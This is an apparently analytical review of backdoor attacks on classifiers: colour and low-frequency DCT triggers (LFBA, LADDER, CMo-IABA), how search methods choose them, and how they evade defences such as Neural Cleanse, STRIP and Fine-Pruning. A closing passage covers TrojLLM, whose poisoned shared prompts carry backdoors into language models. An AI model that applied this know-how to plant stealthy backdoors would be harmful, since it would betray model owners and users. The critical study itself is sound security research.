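Many systems compress or resize images before classifying them, which can erase a delicate trigger. Jiang and colleagues tested the colour trigger against three kinds of processing on CIFAR-10. It still succeeded 96.89% of the time after JPEG compression at 75% quality, 93.61% after slight shrinking and padding, and 87.64% against DeepSweep, a defence that briefly retrains the model and transforms its inputs.

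Its advantage over other triggers depended on the type of processing. Refool, a trigger that imitates reflections in glass, did almost as well, scoring 93.51% after shrinking and 86.37% against DeepSweep. Only JPEG compression produced a clear gap, reducing Refool to 44.57%. An earlier trigger that minimised the l2 distance fell below 16% in all three tests, so small pixel changes may not survive processing.

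Jiang and colleagues credit the search for this robustness as well as for attack success. However, the swarm minimised the loss on unprocessed images, so the search did not reward triggers for surviving compression. The robustness more likely comes from the form of the trigger, since shrinking or smoothing a picture barely changes its overall tint.

The attack also evaded several standard defences. Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored model, and STRIP could not separate triggered images from clean ones, because blending in another picture disturbed the tint. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, never brought attack success below benign accuracy. Spectral Signature, which looks for training images with unusual internal features, found no clear separation either.

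Two defences aimed at colour were partly effective. Randomly shifting the colours of each incoming image slightly sometimes cancelled the trigger and sometimes strengthened it, so the results varied widely over 50 trials. Training with random changes in hue and saturation weakened the triggers, but they still worked. The LUV trigger's success on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.55% to 91.09%, and the success of a trigger in HSV, a colour space based on hue and saturation, fell to about 82%.

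Someone who checks the images against their labels could still detect any of these attacks. Five per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 2,500 images, and each class normally has 5,000. If all the altered images come from other classes, a third of the images in the target class have the wrong label. An owner who opened twenty of that class at random would almost certainly notice the wrong labels, however slight the colour change.

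### Images as sums of waves

The second study places its trigger in the frequencies of an image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves, which range from a constant level to a rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its strength. The inverse transform adds the waves and recovers the original pixels exactly.

For a row of N pixels x₀ … xₙ₋₁, where n = N, the coefficient of wave k is

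Xₖ = cₖ · Σ xⱼ · cos( (2j + 1)kπ ÷ 2N )

The sum runs over all pixels j. The scaling factor cₖ is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) for the other waves. The DCT of an image applies the formula along both its rows and its columns.

Here are three rows of four pixels, with their coefficients rounded to one decimal place.

| Pixels | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 200.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
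| 105, 102, 98, 95 | 200.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 102, 95, 105, 98 | 200.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 7.6 |

The flat row needs only the constant wave. The second row slopes gently, so its change appears almost entirely in X₁, a low frequency. The third row jumps up and down, so its change appears in X₃, the highest frequency. The second and third rows are both at an l2 distance of 7.6 from the flat row.

Smoothing weakens the jumps much more than the slope. If a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels at the edges, the slope keeps about 80% of its strength. The jumps keep only 14%, because each average mixes high and low values.

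JPEG compression has a similar effect for a different reason. It cuts an image into small blocks, computes the DCT of each, and rounds the coefficients to multiples of a step size. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice errors. With steps of 4 for X₁ and 20 for X₃, a coefficient of 7.6 becomes 8 for X₁, which preserves the slope, and 0 for X₃, which removes the jumps.

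A uniform colour shift adds the same number to every pixel, so it changes only the constant wave, which has the lowest possible frequency. This helps explain why Jiang and colleagues' trigger survived compression so well.

### Simulated annealing

In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present LFBA, an attack that changes a few low-frequency coefficients. The trigger specifies which coefficients to change, three by default, and how much to add to each. Qiao's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Security of Visual Neural Networks* (2025), describes the attack in detail.

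LFBA assumes the same attacker access as *Color Backdoor* and also scores triggers by briefly training a surrogate on poisoned images. It adds the trigger's l2 norm to the surrogate's loss, so smaller triggers score better. No coefficient may change by more than a fixed amount, ε, and all changes must fall within roughly the lowest 18% of the frequencies.

Because positions in the frequency grid are discrete, Qiao searches with simulated annealing. The method takes its name from the way a heated metal settles into a more orderly structure as it cools. It works on one candidate at a time:

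1. Make a random change to the current candidate and score the result.
2. If the new candidate is better, accept it.
3. If it is worse, accept it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is and on a number called the temperature.
4. Lower the temperature from time to time and repeat.

In the standard version, where lower scores are better, the probability of accepting a worse candidate is

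probability = exp( −(new score − old score) ÷ T )

Suppose the current trigger scores 0.50 and a proposed change would raise the score to 0.60, which is worse by 0.10. At a temperature of 0.20, the algorithm accepts the change with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%. At 0.05 the probability is 14%, and at 0.01 it is about 1 in 22,000.

Accepting a worse candidate can help when any one change to the current trigger makes it worse but two changes together would improve it. A search that accepts only improvements would stop at that trigger. The high temperature early in annealing lets the search move past it, and the low temperature later keeps the search near the best region it has found.

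Qiao and colleagues describe simulated annealing as "a form of evolutionary algorithm". Both methods vary candidates at random and select them by score, but standard simulated annealing keeps one candidate rather than a population and has no crossover.

The algorithm in Qiao's thesis also differs from standard annealing because it never accepts a worse candidate, which makes it closer to hill climbing. Temperature only controls the size of the proposed changes, which shrink as the temperature falls. The preprint by Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) has a simpler version that draws a completely new random trigger at each step.

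The printed cooling schedule makes the search very short. The temperature starts at 1, each cooling step subtracts 99% of the current value, and the search ends once the temperature drops below 0.01. The temperature therefore falls from 1 to 0.01 in a single step, and the search tries five candidates at each of these two temperatures. At the second, the formula for the size of a change gives zero, so the algorithm as printed tests one random trigger and at most five variations of it.

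The search probably tried only a handful of triggers. The short schedule could be a misprint for the more usual one, which multiplies the temperature by 0.99 each time and would give about 2,300 candidates. But Qiao reports that the search took 39 seconds on CIFAR-10, which fits the short schedule much better. With 2,300 candidates, it would have had less than 0.02 seconds to train and score each one, which is implausibly fast for the VGG16 surrogate.

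### What LFBA achieved

Qiao tested LFBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The surrogates were VGG networks, and the victims had different architectures, mostly ResNets. At a 5% poisoning rate, attack success was between 99.72% and 99.97%, and benign accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

Triggers made without any search succeeded almost as often, so those success rates don't show that the search was useful. On CIFAR-10, LFBA succeeded 99.88% of the time, compared with 99.82% for FTrojan, a frequency trigger that Wang and colleagues designed by hand, and 98.24% for the BadNets patch. Qiao does not report results for a random low-frequency trigger of the same size, which would test the search most directly.

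The choice of surrogate made little difference either. Qiao tried all sixteen combinations of four surrogate and four victim architectures on CIFAR-10, and success was above 99% every time. The victim's own architecture was often not the best surrogate. Good triggers may transfer well between models, but the results would look the same if almost any trigger of this kind worked.

LFBA has better similarity scores than competing attacks. Qiao averaged the scores over 500 test images from each dataset. Qiao and colleagues add the GTSRB dataset in the preprint.

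| Dataset | LFBA: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | FTrojan: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.31 dB, 0.9971, 0.0001 | 41.16 dB, 0.9946, 0.0006 |
| GTSRB | 43.71 dB, 0.9943, 0.0003 | 41.11 dB, 0.9885, 0.0007 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.54 dB, 0.9942, 0.0002 | 42.28 dB, 0.9931, 0.0003 |
| CelebA | 46.27 dB, 0.9953, 0.0001 | 42.25 dB, 0.9904, 0.0002 |

A PSNR of 44.31 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 1.6 levels out of 255, and FTrojan's 41.16 dB to about 2.2 levels. Both changes are so small that the difference between them may not matter to a viewer. LFBA's stronger advantage over FTrojan is its performance after image processing.

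Qiao ran the same search over the whole spectrum to test the effect of limiting it to low frequencies. The table compares both versions with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the LFBA model's benign accuracy after each kind of processing, which shows how much accuracy the defender loses by using it. All figures are percentages.

| Processing | BadNets success | LFBA success | Full-spectrum success | Benign accuracy, LFBA |
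|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.78 | 99.88 | 99.73 | 92.91 |
| Mild Gaussian blur | 15.11 | 98.52 | 7.81 | 72.23 |
| Stronger Gaussian blur | 6.88 | 97.27 | 3.59 | 53.54 |
| BM3D noise removal | 98.44 | 99.09 | 13.58 | 88.31 |
| JPEG, 90% quality | 97.85 | 89.75 | 9.54 | 82.72 |
| JPEG, 50% quality | 92.59 | 75.93 | 8.54 | 76.19 |

The two versions of LFBA are equally effective on unprocessed images, but the full-spectrum version almost stops working after any of these operations. Its search scored triggers only on unprocessed images, so it did not penalise high frequencies. The attack's robustness therefore comes from Qiao's decision, made before the search began, to restrict the region.

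Qiao also writes that LFBA can circumvent JPEG compression, but this is only partly true. Its success fell to 75.93% at 50% quality, well below that of the more visible BadNets patch. JPEG rounds low frequencies too, and more coarsely at lower quality, so it can erase a very faint low-frequency trigger.

The BadNets figures vary between studies. Jiang and colleagues found that JPEG compression at 75% quality reduced the patch's success on CIFAR-10 to 41.56%, while Qiao measured 92.59% at the harsher 50% setting. They presumably used different patches or training settings. A new trigger's lead over BadNets therefore depends partly on how its designers implemented BadNets.

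LFBA evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning in Qiao's tests, much as the colour trigger had. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction also looked normal. Qiao concedes that black-box attacks such as this one are less robust against the newest defences than attacks in which the attacker controls training.

The evidence that LFBA evades frequency inspection is weaker. Qiao averaged the spectra of 10,000 images and found that LFBA's average was closer to that of clean images than any rival attack's was. But a defender could train a classifier to recognise triggered spectra, and Qiao reports no detection rate for such a classifier. It might learn to detect LFBA even if the change to each image is small, because LFBA adds the same values to the same coefficients in every poisoned image.

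The attack can work with fewer poisoned images than its default setting uses. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded over 86% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. At that rate, fewer than one in twenty pictures in the target class would have the wrong label, compared with one in three at the default setting. At 0.1%, success fell to around 20%.

### Where the limit is set

With a hard limit, the attacker doesn't have to choose λ, the weight that trades attack success against stealth. The limit also rules out the worst results, such as a trigger that works perfectly because it turns every picture purple. But among triggers within the limit, the search doesn't favour the less visible ones. If larger changes are easier for a model to learn, the search will tend to use all the change the limit allows, and the final trigger's visibility will depend mainly on where the limit was set.

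Jiang and colleagues chose a loose limit for PSNR. The *Appendix for Color Backdoor* gives 0.9 for PSNR and 20 for SSIM, but SSIM cannot exceed 1, so the two values were evidently swapped. A PSNR of 20 dB allows a typical change of about 25 levels out of 255, and the BadNets patch that Wang and colleagues measured at 23.8 dB would pass. The limits on SSIM (0.9) and LPIPS (0.02) may be stricter in practice. The main paper doesn't give the scores of the triggers that the swarm found, so readers can't tell which limit constrained the search or how close the triggers came to it.

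The main paper instead offers example pictures, which look more natural with the limits than without them. Jiang and colleagues call the colour shift imperceptible to a defender who has never seen the original. They also explain the trigger's resistance to colour changes in training by saying that altered and original images have "two extremely different color styles". Both statements can be true, since a strong tint may look like a choice of lighting or camera. But in that case the trigger is stealthy because it looks plausible, which the limits don't measure.

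Qiao tested LFBA with different values of the limit ε. On traffic signs, with ε at 0.1, the success rate was 77% when the trigger changed one coefficient and 92.8% when it changed four. Lowering ε to 0.01 brought success below 20%. With ε at 1, changing one coefficient was enough for nearly 100% success, but Qiao warns that such a large change could be visible in the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in success came as ε fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so a limit that suits one dataset may ruin the attack on another.

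Each run returns only one trigger, so an attacker who uses hard limits has to repeat the search at each setting to find this out. LADDER avoids these repeated searches by keeping success and stealth as separate objectives.

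## LADDER: keeping several objectives apart

*LADDER* (NDSS security conference, 2025), by Dazhuang Liu, Yanqi Qiao and three colleagues at Delft, gives every candidate trigger three separate scores and never adds them up. The search keeps a population of triggers with different trade-offs among the scores, and the attacker picks one at the end. Like LFBA's triggers, these consist of a few altered low-frequency coefficients.

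The Delft team justifies this design by arguing that attackers can't easily choose the weight between success and stealth (the λ of the two-level problem) and that a bad choice ruins the trigger. They say LADDER finds practical triggers "without the need for tuning sensitive coefficients".

### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose an attacker has three candidate triggers and wants to minimise two costs, such as visibility and failure rate. Trigger P has costs (0, 10), Q has (6, 6) and R has (10, 0). A weighted sum gives the first cost a weight w between 0 and 1, gives the second 1 − w, and picks the lowest total:

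P: 10(1 − w)  Q: 6  R: 10w

Q beats P only if w is at most 0.4, and it beats R only if w is at least 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so an attacker who tries every weight will find only P and R.

Q may still be the trigger the attacker wants. One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither P nor R dominates Q, because each is worse than Q on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, and here it includes P, Q and R.

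On a graph of the two costs, the straight line from P to R passes through (5, 5), and Q lies on its worse side. If Q were at (4, 4) instead, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. The problem therefore depends on the shape of the front, which an attacker doesn't know in advance.

Hard limits also avoid the problem, since an attacker who minimises the second objective while capping the first at 7 gets Q. The example counts against weighted sums, but not against single-objective searches with limits, such as the colour swarm.

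### Four aims and three scores

LADDER's attacker has the same access as LFBA's. The trigger should work, be hard to see in the image, leave no obvious mark in the image's frequency spectrum, and survive processing such as compression. A candidate is a list of positions in the spectrum, three per colour channel in the experiments, with an amount δ to add at each. The search tries to minimise three numbers:

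O₁ = the surrogate model's loss on clean and poisoned images

O₂ = √( Σ δₖ² )

O₃ = the length of Σ ( position of coefficient k − position of the constant wave )

LFBA's two limits, on the size of each δ and on the low-frequency region, apply as well.

O₂ covers two of the four aims with one score, because the discrete cosine transform preserves l2 distance, so a small change to the spectrum is an equally small change to the image. In the LFBA example, the four-pixel rows differed from the flat row by 7.6 in both pixels and coefficients.

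LADDER uses O₂ to limit how much the spectrum changes, but it has no score for how suspicious the change looks. Adding 0.3 to one coefficient and adding 0.1 to nine coefficients both give an O₂ of 0.3, though a single spike may be easier for a defender to find.

O₃ rewards triggers near the constant wave. With coefficients at row and column positions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the positions sum to (3, 2), and the score is the length of that vector, 3.6. Moving the last coefficient to (1, 1) lowers the score to 2.8.

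The definition of O₁ includes clean images, which should protect benign accuracy. However, the printed evaluation procedure sums the loss only over a set that the paper defines as the poisoned images. Taken literally, this procedure would leave benign accuracy out of the search.

### One round of the search

The search starts with ten random triggers. It scores each one by planting it in a subset of the training data, training a surrogate model on that data for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and recording the loss. For every trigger, the surrogate starts from the same weights, already trained on the clean task, so it doesn't have to be trained from scratch.

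Crossover then swaps a position or an amount between two triggers, and mutation slightly shifts one of these values. If a new trigger breaks one of the limits, the procedure repeats the variation until the result is within them. This produces ten new triggers, and the search must then select ten of the twenty to keep.

It does so by non-dominated sorting. The first front contains the triggers that no other trigger dominates, the second contains those dominated only by triggers in the first, and so on. Whole fronts survive, best first, as long as they fit into the ten places.

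LADDER fills the remaining places with the triggers whose three scores are closest to the attacker's preferred values. The table shows this with two scores, invented numbers and a preferred point of (0.4, 0.4).

| Trigger | Loss | l2 | Dominating trigger | Distance to preferred point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | none | 0.58 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | none | 0.14 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | none | 0.45 |
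| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | B | 0.20 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | C | 0.51 |

With four places, the whole first front (A, B and C) survives and D takes the last place. With only two places, the first front doesn't fit, so the printed algorithm ranks all the remaining triggers by distance, not just those in the first front. B and D would survive, even though B is better than D on both scores, and A and C would be dropped, even though no trigger dominates them.

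NSGA-II, the standard algorithm of this type, would keep A and C because it favours isolated candidates to cover the whole front. The Delft team consider this spread a fault because triggers at the ends of the front are either invisible but useless or effective but obvious. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, selecting by preference had moved most triggers into or near the desired region after 50 rounds, while ordinary sorting left them scattered.

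When the search ends, the attacker chooses the trigger whose scores are closest to the best value reached on each objective, a step that *LADDER*'s conference slides also describe. The attacker then releases a dataset that contains this trigger.

The default search runs for 20 rounds and scores 210 triggers, including the starting ones. Each trigger takes 20 epochs of surrogate training, for a total of 4,200 epochs. A victim model in the experiments trains for 200 epochs, so the search takes less compute than about 21 full training runs of similar size, because it uses only a subset of the data. The colour swarm scored about twenty times as many candidates but gave each one much less training.

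*Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024), which appeared a few months before the LADDER preprint, also used this kind of search. It used NSGA-II to choose colour-channel ratios for its trigger, with benign accuracy, attack success and SSIM as the measures.

### The comparison with weighted gradients

The Delft team ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 to show that weighting the objectives causes trouble in practice. They used gradient descent to minimise α times the model's loss plus (1 − α) times the trigger's l2 norm, alternating between updating the trigger and updating the model. They ran each value of α ten times.

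Larger values of α gave triggers that worked better and were easier to see, but nearly all of the change happened between 0.425 and 0.475. Below that range the triggers mostly failed, and above it they were large. At 0.45, repeated runs gave very different results, so even an attacker who had found the right weight couldn't rely on it.

A front shaped like P, Q and R would produce a sudden jump from one extreme to the other. Unstable training could also produce one, and the large spread at 0.45 suggests this explanation. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

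When the Delft team plotted the gradient triggers next to LADDER's, most of LADDER's lay in the region they wanted, with high attack success and an l2 norm below 0.4, while the gradient triggers lay well outside it. But the two methods differ in more than the optimiser. The gradient search started from random noise and could alter every pixel, while LADDER could alter only a few low-frequency coefficients. LADDER's selection rule also pushed its triggers towards the same region that was used to judge the comparison. Running the same evolutionary search with a weighted sum of the scores, on the same low-frequency triggers and for the same number of trials, would show how much keeping the scores separate contributes.

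### Success and visibility on five datasets

The main experiments used SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), GTSRB, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and CelebA, where three yes-or-no facial attributes combine into eight classes. The surrogates were VGG networks of various depths. The victims were a small convolutional network for SVHN and versions of ResNet18 for the other datasets. The poisoning rate was 5%. The table gives results for LADDER's final triggers, with accuracy and attack success in per cent. The similarity scores are averages over 1,000 test images.

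| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Benign accuracy | Attack success | l2 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.81 | 92.19 | 99.77 | 0.278 | 45.99 dB | 0.9973 | 0.0003 |
| GTSRB | 98.55 | 98.37 | 99.93 | 0.341 | 44.23 dB | 0.9943 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.14 | 92.82 | 99.99 | 0.318 | 44.81 dB | 0.9976 | 0.0001 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.60 | 54.20 | 99.54 | 0.613 | 45.14 dB | 0.9976 | 0.0010 |
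| CelebA | 79.20 | 79.57 | 99.90 | 0.413 | 48.57 dB | 0.9974 | 0.0002 |

The l2 values here assume pixels between 0 and 1. On a 0 to 255 scale, the PSNR figures correspond to typical changes of 1 to 1.6 levels per pixel, which nobody would see.

The Delft team compared LADDER with eight other attacks: BadNets, Refool, SIG (a faint wave across the picture), WaNet (a slight warp), Narcissus, and three frequency triggers, FTrojan, FIBA and DUBA. Narcissus normally leaves labels correct, but the team relabelled its images to match the other attacks, so they tested a version its designers had not intended.

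The nine attacks have similar success rates. Every attack exceeded 96% on every dataset, except FIBA on Tiny-ImageNet, at 92.14%. LADDER lowered benign accuracy by 0.23 points on average, less than most of the others. As with LFBA, the comparison lacks a random low-frequency trigger of the same size.

The paper reports that LADDER's trigger is the least visible in 18 of 20 comparisons, but its table supports 17, because FTrojan also has a slightly lower LPIPS on SVHN. LADDER's PSNR is 2.9 to 6.3 dB higher than that of FTrojan, whose trigger was already very faint.

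One exception the paper concedes is probably a mistake. WaNet has a smaller l2 norm than LADDER on SVHN, 0.197 against 0.278, yet its PSNR is only 37.72 dB. For images of that size, this PSNR requires an l2 norm of at least 0.72, so the two figures can't describe the same changes on the same scale. WaNet's figures for CelebA are inconsistent in the same way, and the Delft team cite them as evidence that PSNR is an inconsistent measure of trigger size. But PSNR is calculated directly from the l2 distance, so the team more likely measured WaNet's l2 norm differently.

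LFBA is a more informative comparison because it searched over the same kind of trigger with a single score and apparently tried only a handful of candidates. LADDER's PSNR is higher by about 0.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 1.6 dB on Tiny-ImageNet and 2.3 dB on CelebA, but its LPIPS is worse on Tiny-ImageNet and CelebA. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 99.88% for LFBA and 99.99% for LADDER. LADDER's three separate scores and roughly 200 trials seem to have made the trigger slightly fainter, though part of that gain may come from the extra trials alone.

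### Surviving image processing

The Delft team processed triggered CIFAR-10 images in eight ways before the victim model classified them. The table gives attack success in per cent, with LADDER's benign accuracy in the last column. Wiener filtering removes noise, and "full spectrum" is LADDER without the restriction to low frequencies.

| Processing | BadNets | FIBA | DUBA | FTrojan | LADDER | LADDER, full spectrum | Benign accuracy, LADDER |
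|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.78 | 97.60 | 99.99 | 99.82 | 99.95 | 99.94 | 92.82 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 15.11 | 94.48 | 6.31 | 6.47 | 95.17 | 6.32 | 66.41 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 by 5 | 6.88 | 93.71 | 3.44 | 3.25 | 94.33 | 2.52 | 61.21 |
| Wiener filter, 3 by 3 | 88.11 | 95.17 | 53.42 | 10.54 | 94.83 | 8.56 | 67.11 |
| Wiener filter, 5 by 5 | 96.43 | 94.79 | 92.40 | 5.28 | 92.65 | 4.49 | 47.15 |
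| Brightness 1.1 | 97.27 | 44.19 | 95.15 | 74.83 | 91.94 | 8.81 | 80.36 |
| Brightness 1.5 | 91.76 | 38.67 | 99.46 | 75.52 | 83.32 | 8.77 | 77.15 |
| JPEG, 90% quality | 97.85 | 82.18 | 11.18 | 9.36 | 89.86 | 9.57 | 91.72 |
| JPEG, 50% quality | 92.59 | 38.67 | 8.80 | 8.58 | 79.79 | 6.45 | 76.09 |
| Average of the eight | 73.3 | 72.7 | 46.3 | 24.2 | 90.2 | 6.9 | 70.9 |

LADDER has the best average by a wide margin because it doesn't do badly on any of the eight tests, though it comes first in only two, both of them blurs. The BadNets patch beat it under JPEG compression and both brightness settings but failed completely under blur. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim processes images would prefer LADDER, while one who knows that the victim only compresses them could use a plain patch.

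The published averages for FTrojan and LADDER's full-spectrum version include results on unprocessed images, while those for LADDER and the other attacks in the table don't. The averages above exclude these results for every attack. FIBA's results for brightness 1.5 and JPEG at 50% quality are identical to two decimal places in both benign accuracy and attack success, which suggests a copying error that may affect its average.

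The full-spectrum column is the most informative. According to the paper, this version used the same settings apart from the region. If so, O₃ still rewarded triggers close to the constant wave, and the search could move there. Yet the triggers it found worked on less than 10% of the images after every kind of processing. The robustness therefore seems to have come from the hard limit on the region, as it did in LFBA, and O₃ seems to have done little on its own.

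The brightness results are odd. Multiplying every pixel by 1.1 also multiplies the trigger by 1.1, so it shouldn't erase a high-frequency trigger. FTrojan did keep three quarters of its success, but LADDER's full-spectrum version fell to 8.81%. The Delft team say that brightness adjustment works on the pixels and leaves low frequencies intact, but that doesn't explain why the higher ones should vanish.

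Most of the processing also lowered the model's benign accuracy. Only JPEG compression at 90% quality left it nearly unchanged, and the attack still succeeded nine times in ten at that setting. The stronger Wiener filter halved the model's accuracy but barely affected the trigger.

### Other defences

*LADDER* also reports tests against four familiar defences:

- Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models anomaly scores below its alarm level on all five datasets.
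- STRIP could not separate triggered images from clean ones on SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-10.
- Fine-Pruning lowered benign accuracy faster than attack success on the same three datasets, so its user would ruin the model before removing the backdoor.
- Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions behind a prediction, showed almost the same regions for clean and triggered images.

According to the Delft team, STRIP fails because blending in another image destroys the low-frequency pattern, so the model's prediction changes as it would for a clean image. This is also a weakness in the attack, since the trigger stops working when something else disturbs the low frequencies. The eight kinds of processing mostly alter high frequencies, and a defence that slightly altered the low ones might do better.

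The main evidence for LADDER's stealth in the spectrum is a set of pictures showing the difference between the spectra of an original image and its triggered version. The rival attacks left bright spots, while LADDER's picture was almost black. That fits its small l2 norm, but a defender would need the originals to make such a picture, and how dark it looks depends on the brightness scale. As with LFBA, the detection rate of a classifier trained on triggered spectra would be stronger evidence. The Delft team tentatively propose a related defence that checks how quickly the average spectrum falls off towards high frequencies.

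LADDER also tests whether triggers transfer between architectures on CIFAR-10, using VGG16, ResNet18, GoogLeNet and a vision transformer each as both surrogate and victim. Attack success stayed high in every pairing, and using the same architecture for both didn't always give the best result. As with LFBA, this could mean that good triggers transfer or that most triggers of this kind work.

### A version for radar images

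*CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies multi-objective search to synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground or sea from radar echoes recorded by a moving aircraft or satellite. Classifiers identify ships and military vehicles in these pictures.

LADDER searches for triggers with two objectives: maximising attack success and minimising the l2 distance between the altered image and the original. It treats benign accuracy as a constraint, requiring the backdoored model's classification error to stay close to a clean model's. The search starts with random combinations of pixels with Gaussian noise, then improves these triggers using a version of NSGA-II adapted to discrete choices.

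Checking that constraint requires both a clean model and a backdoored one, so the attacker must be able to train models on similar data. *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method*, a patent abstract by Li, Weng and colleagues, suggests how this might work. The patent's inventors include all four CMo-IABA researchers, although it may not describe the same method. The procedure trains a clean model, optimises the trigger offline, plants it in the training data and trains the clean model further on that data. This would suit an attacker who controls training or uses the model as a surrogate. The procedure doesn't establish that the trigger would work on an unknown victim model, which is the case LADDER tests.

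Zeng and colleagues compared CMo-IABA with five other attacks on six types of neural network, using two collections of radar images, FUSAR-Ship for ships and MSTAR for military targets. They report that CMo-IABA was better on both attack success and l2 distance, but the abstract gives no figures for either. Its advantage on l2 distance is unsurprising, because its search minimises that distance. Radar images are naturally grainy, so an analyst might overlook extra grain but notice one bright dot in open water with the same l2 distance.

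### Where the weighing comes back

A multi-objective search can produce many triggers that balance the objectives differently, without assigning weights to them, but the attacker can release only one. LADDER makes that choice in two places.

It first does so through the preferred values, which pull the population towards one part of the front in every round. On CIFAR-10 these were 0.9 for O₁, 0.4 for O₂ and 8 for O₃. The final triggers on the five datasets have l2 norms between 0.28 and 0.61, so the visible change ended up fairly close to what the team had asked for. The value for O₁ is hard to interpret because O₁ is a loss, but a figure caption presents 0.9 as an attack success rate, and the stated target in the accompanying text is success above 99%.

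The units of the scores also act as weights, because the algorithm as printed measures plain distance to the preferred values without rescaling the scores. A trigger with an l2 norm of 1.6, four times the preferred size and about 12 dB worse in PSNR, is only 1.2 away from the target. A trigger with an O₃ of 10 is 2 away, so the search would keep the first trigger, which is far more visible, over the second, whose coefficients sit at slightly higher frequencies. If the target is a single point, as in the printed algorithm, the search also penalizes triggers that are better than requested, because l2 norms of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.4.

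The final selection depends on units in the same way. Among P, Q and R, the best value on each cost is zero. Q is 8.5 away from (0, 0) and the others are 10 away, so the rule picks Q. If the attacker records the second cost of the same triggers in units half as large, the costs become (0, 20), (6, 12) and (10, 0). The distances are then 20, 13.4 and 10, so the rule picks R.

Preferred values are easier to choose than weights, since the attacker decides how large a change is acceptable rather than how many points of attack success a unit of l2 is worth. They also let the search reach a compromise like Q. But they remove the main benefit of a multi-objective search, which is showing the attacker the whole range of trade-offs in one run. LADDER discards triggers far from the preferred values, so an attacker who later wants a fainter trigger may have to search again with different values.

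The search leaves out some trade-offs. The poisoning rate is fixed at 5%, and none of the three scores measures how many wrong labels this adds to the training data. An attacker could add the number of poisoned images as a fourth objective, but one candidate would then dominate another less often. Non-dominated sorting would therefore eliminate fewer triggers, and the preferred values would have more influence on the outcome.

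## TrojLLM: reinforcement learning over text triggers

An attacker can make an image trigger gradually fainter, so a search like LADDER's has many compromises between attack success and detectability to choose from. A word can't be partly present in a sentence, and adding even one can look out of place or change the meaning. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to recover triggers for defence, points out that gradient methods designed for images also don't carry over directly to text.

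In *TrojLLM*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to find text triggers from a language model's outputs alone. They describe the triggers as "universal and stealthy". Their experiments test universality, meaning that one trigger works on many inputs, much more thoroughly than stealth.

### A backdoor in the prompt

A company can adapt a language model to a task by adding the same short text, called a prompt, to every input. With a suitable prompt, a general model can classify film reviews by predicting a word such as "good" or "bad" after each one. Prompts consist of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

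The attacker in TrojLLM can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but can't see or change the weights, so the backdoor goes into the prompt. The attacker uploads a poisoned prompt to a prompt-sharing website, someone downloads it to build a classifier, and the attacker later adds the trigger to an input. This stretches the usual meaning of "backdoor", because the model learns nothing new, but Xue and colleagues argue that a fixed prompt acts as an extension of the model's parameters.

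The arrangement also means the search needs much less computation than in the image attacks, where every candidate trigger required some training. Here the model never changes, so the attacker can score a candidate by adding it to a few labelled examples and reading the outputs. The experiments used 16 training examples per class, so each candidate takes 32 queries on a two-class task.

### Choosing words as actions

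The search builds a trigger one token at a time. In the terms of reinforcement learning, it works like this:

| Term | Meaning in the trigger search |
|---|---|
| State | The trigger tokens chosen so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Policy | A small network that gives each possible next token a probability |
| Reward | A score for the finished trigger, computed from the victim model's outputs |

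The policy follows *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a method for finding ordinary prompts. It is a frozen copy of distilGPT-2, a small language model, with one added component that the attacker trains.

For each example, the reward depends on a gap between probabilities:

gap = P(target label) − highest P(any other label)

If the victim model gives the target label a probability of 0.2 and the other label 0.8, the gap is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A better trigger might narrow it to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. The attack still fails on that example, but the reward is higher because the trigger is closer to succeeding. Xue and colleagues multiply the gap by a constant, which is slightly larger when the attack succeeds, and add up the results over the examples.

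When a service returns only a label, the attacker treats the predicted label as having probability 1, so every gap is either 1 or −1. A near miss on a single example then scores the same as a distant one, though the total still rises as more examples reach the target. Average attack success over four models was only slightly lower without the probabilities, at 93.7% compared with 94.9%.

On four of the five datasets, the trigger is a single token, so the policy makes one choice, always from the same starting state. The problem reduces to finding the best token in a vocabulary. The fifth dataset uses three-token triggers, which require a sequence of decisions.

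### A policy-gradient update with three words

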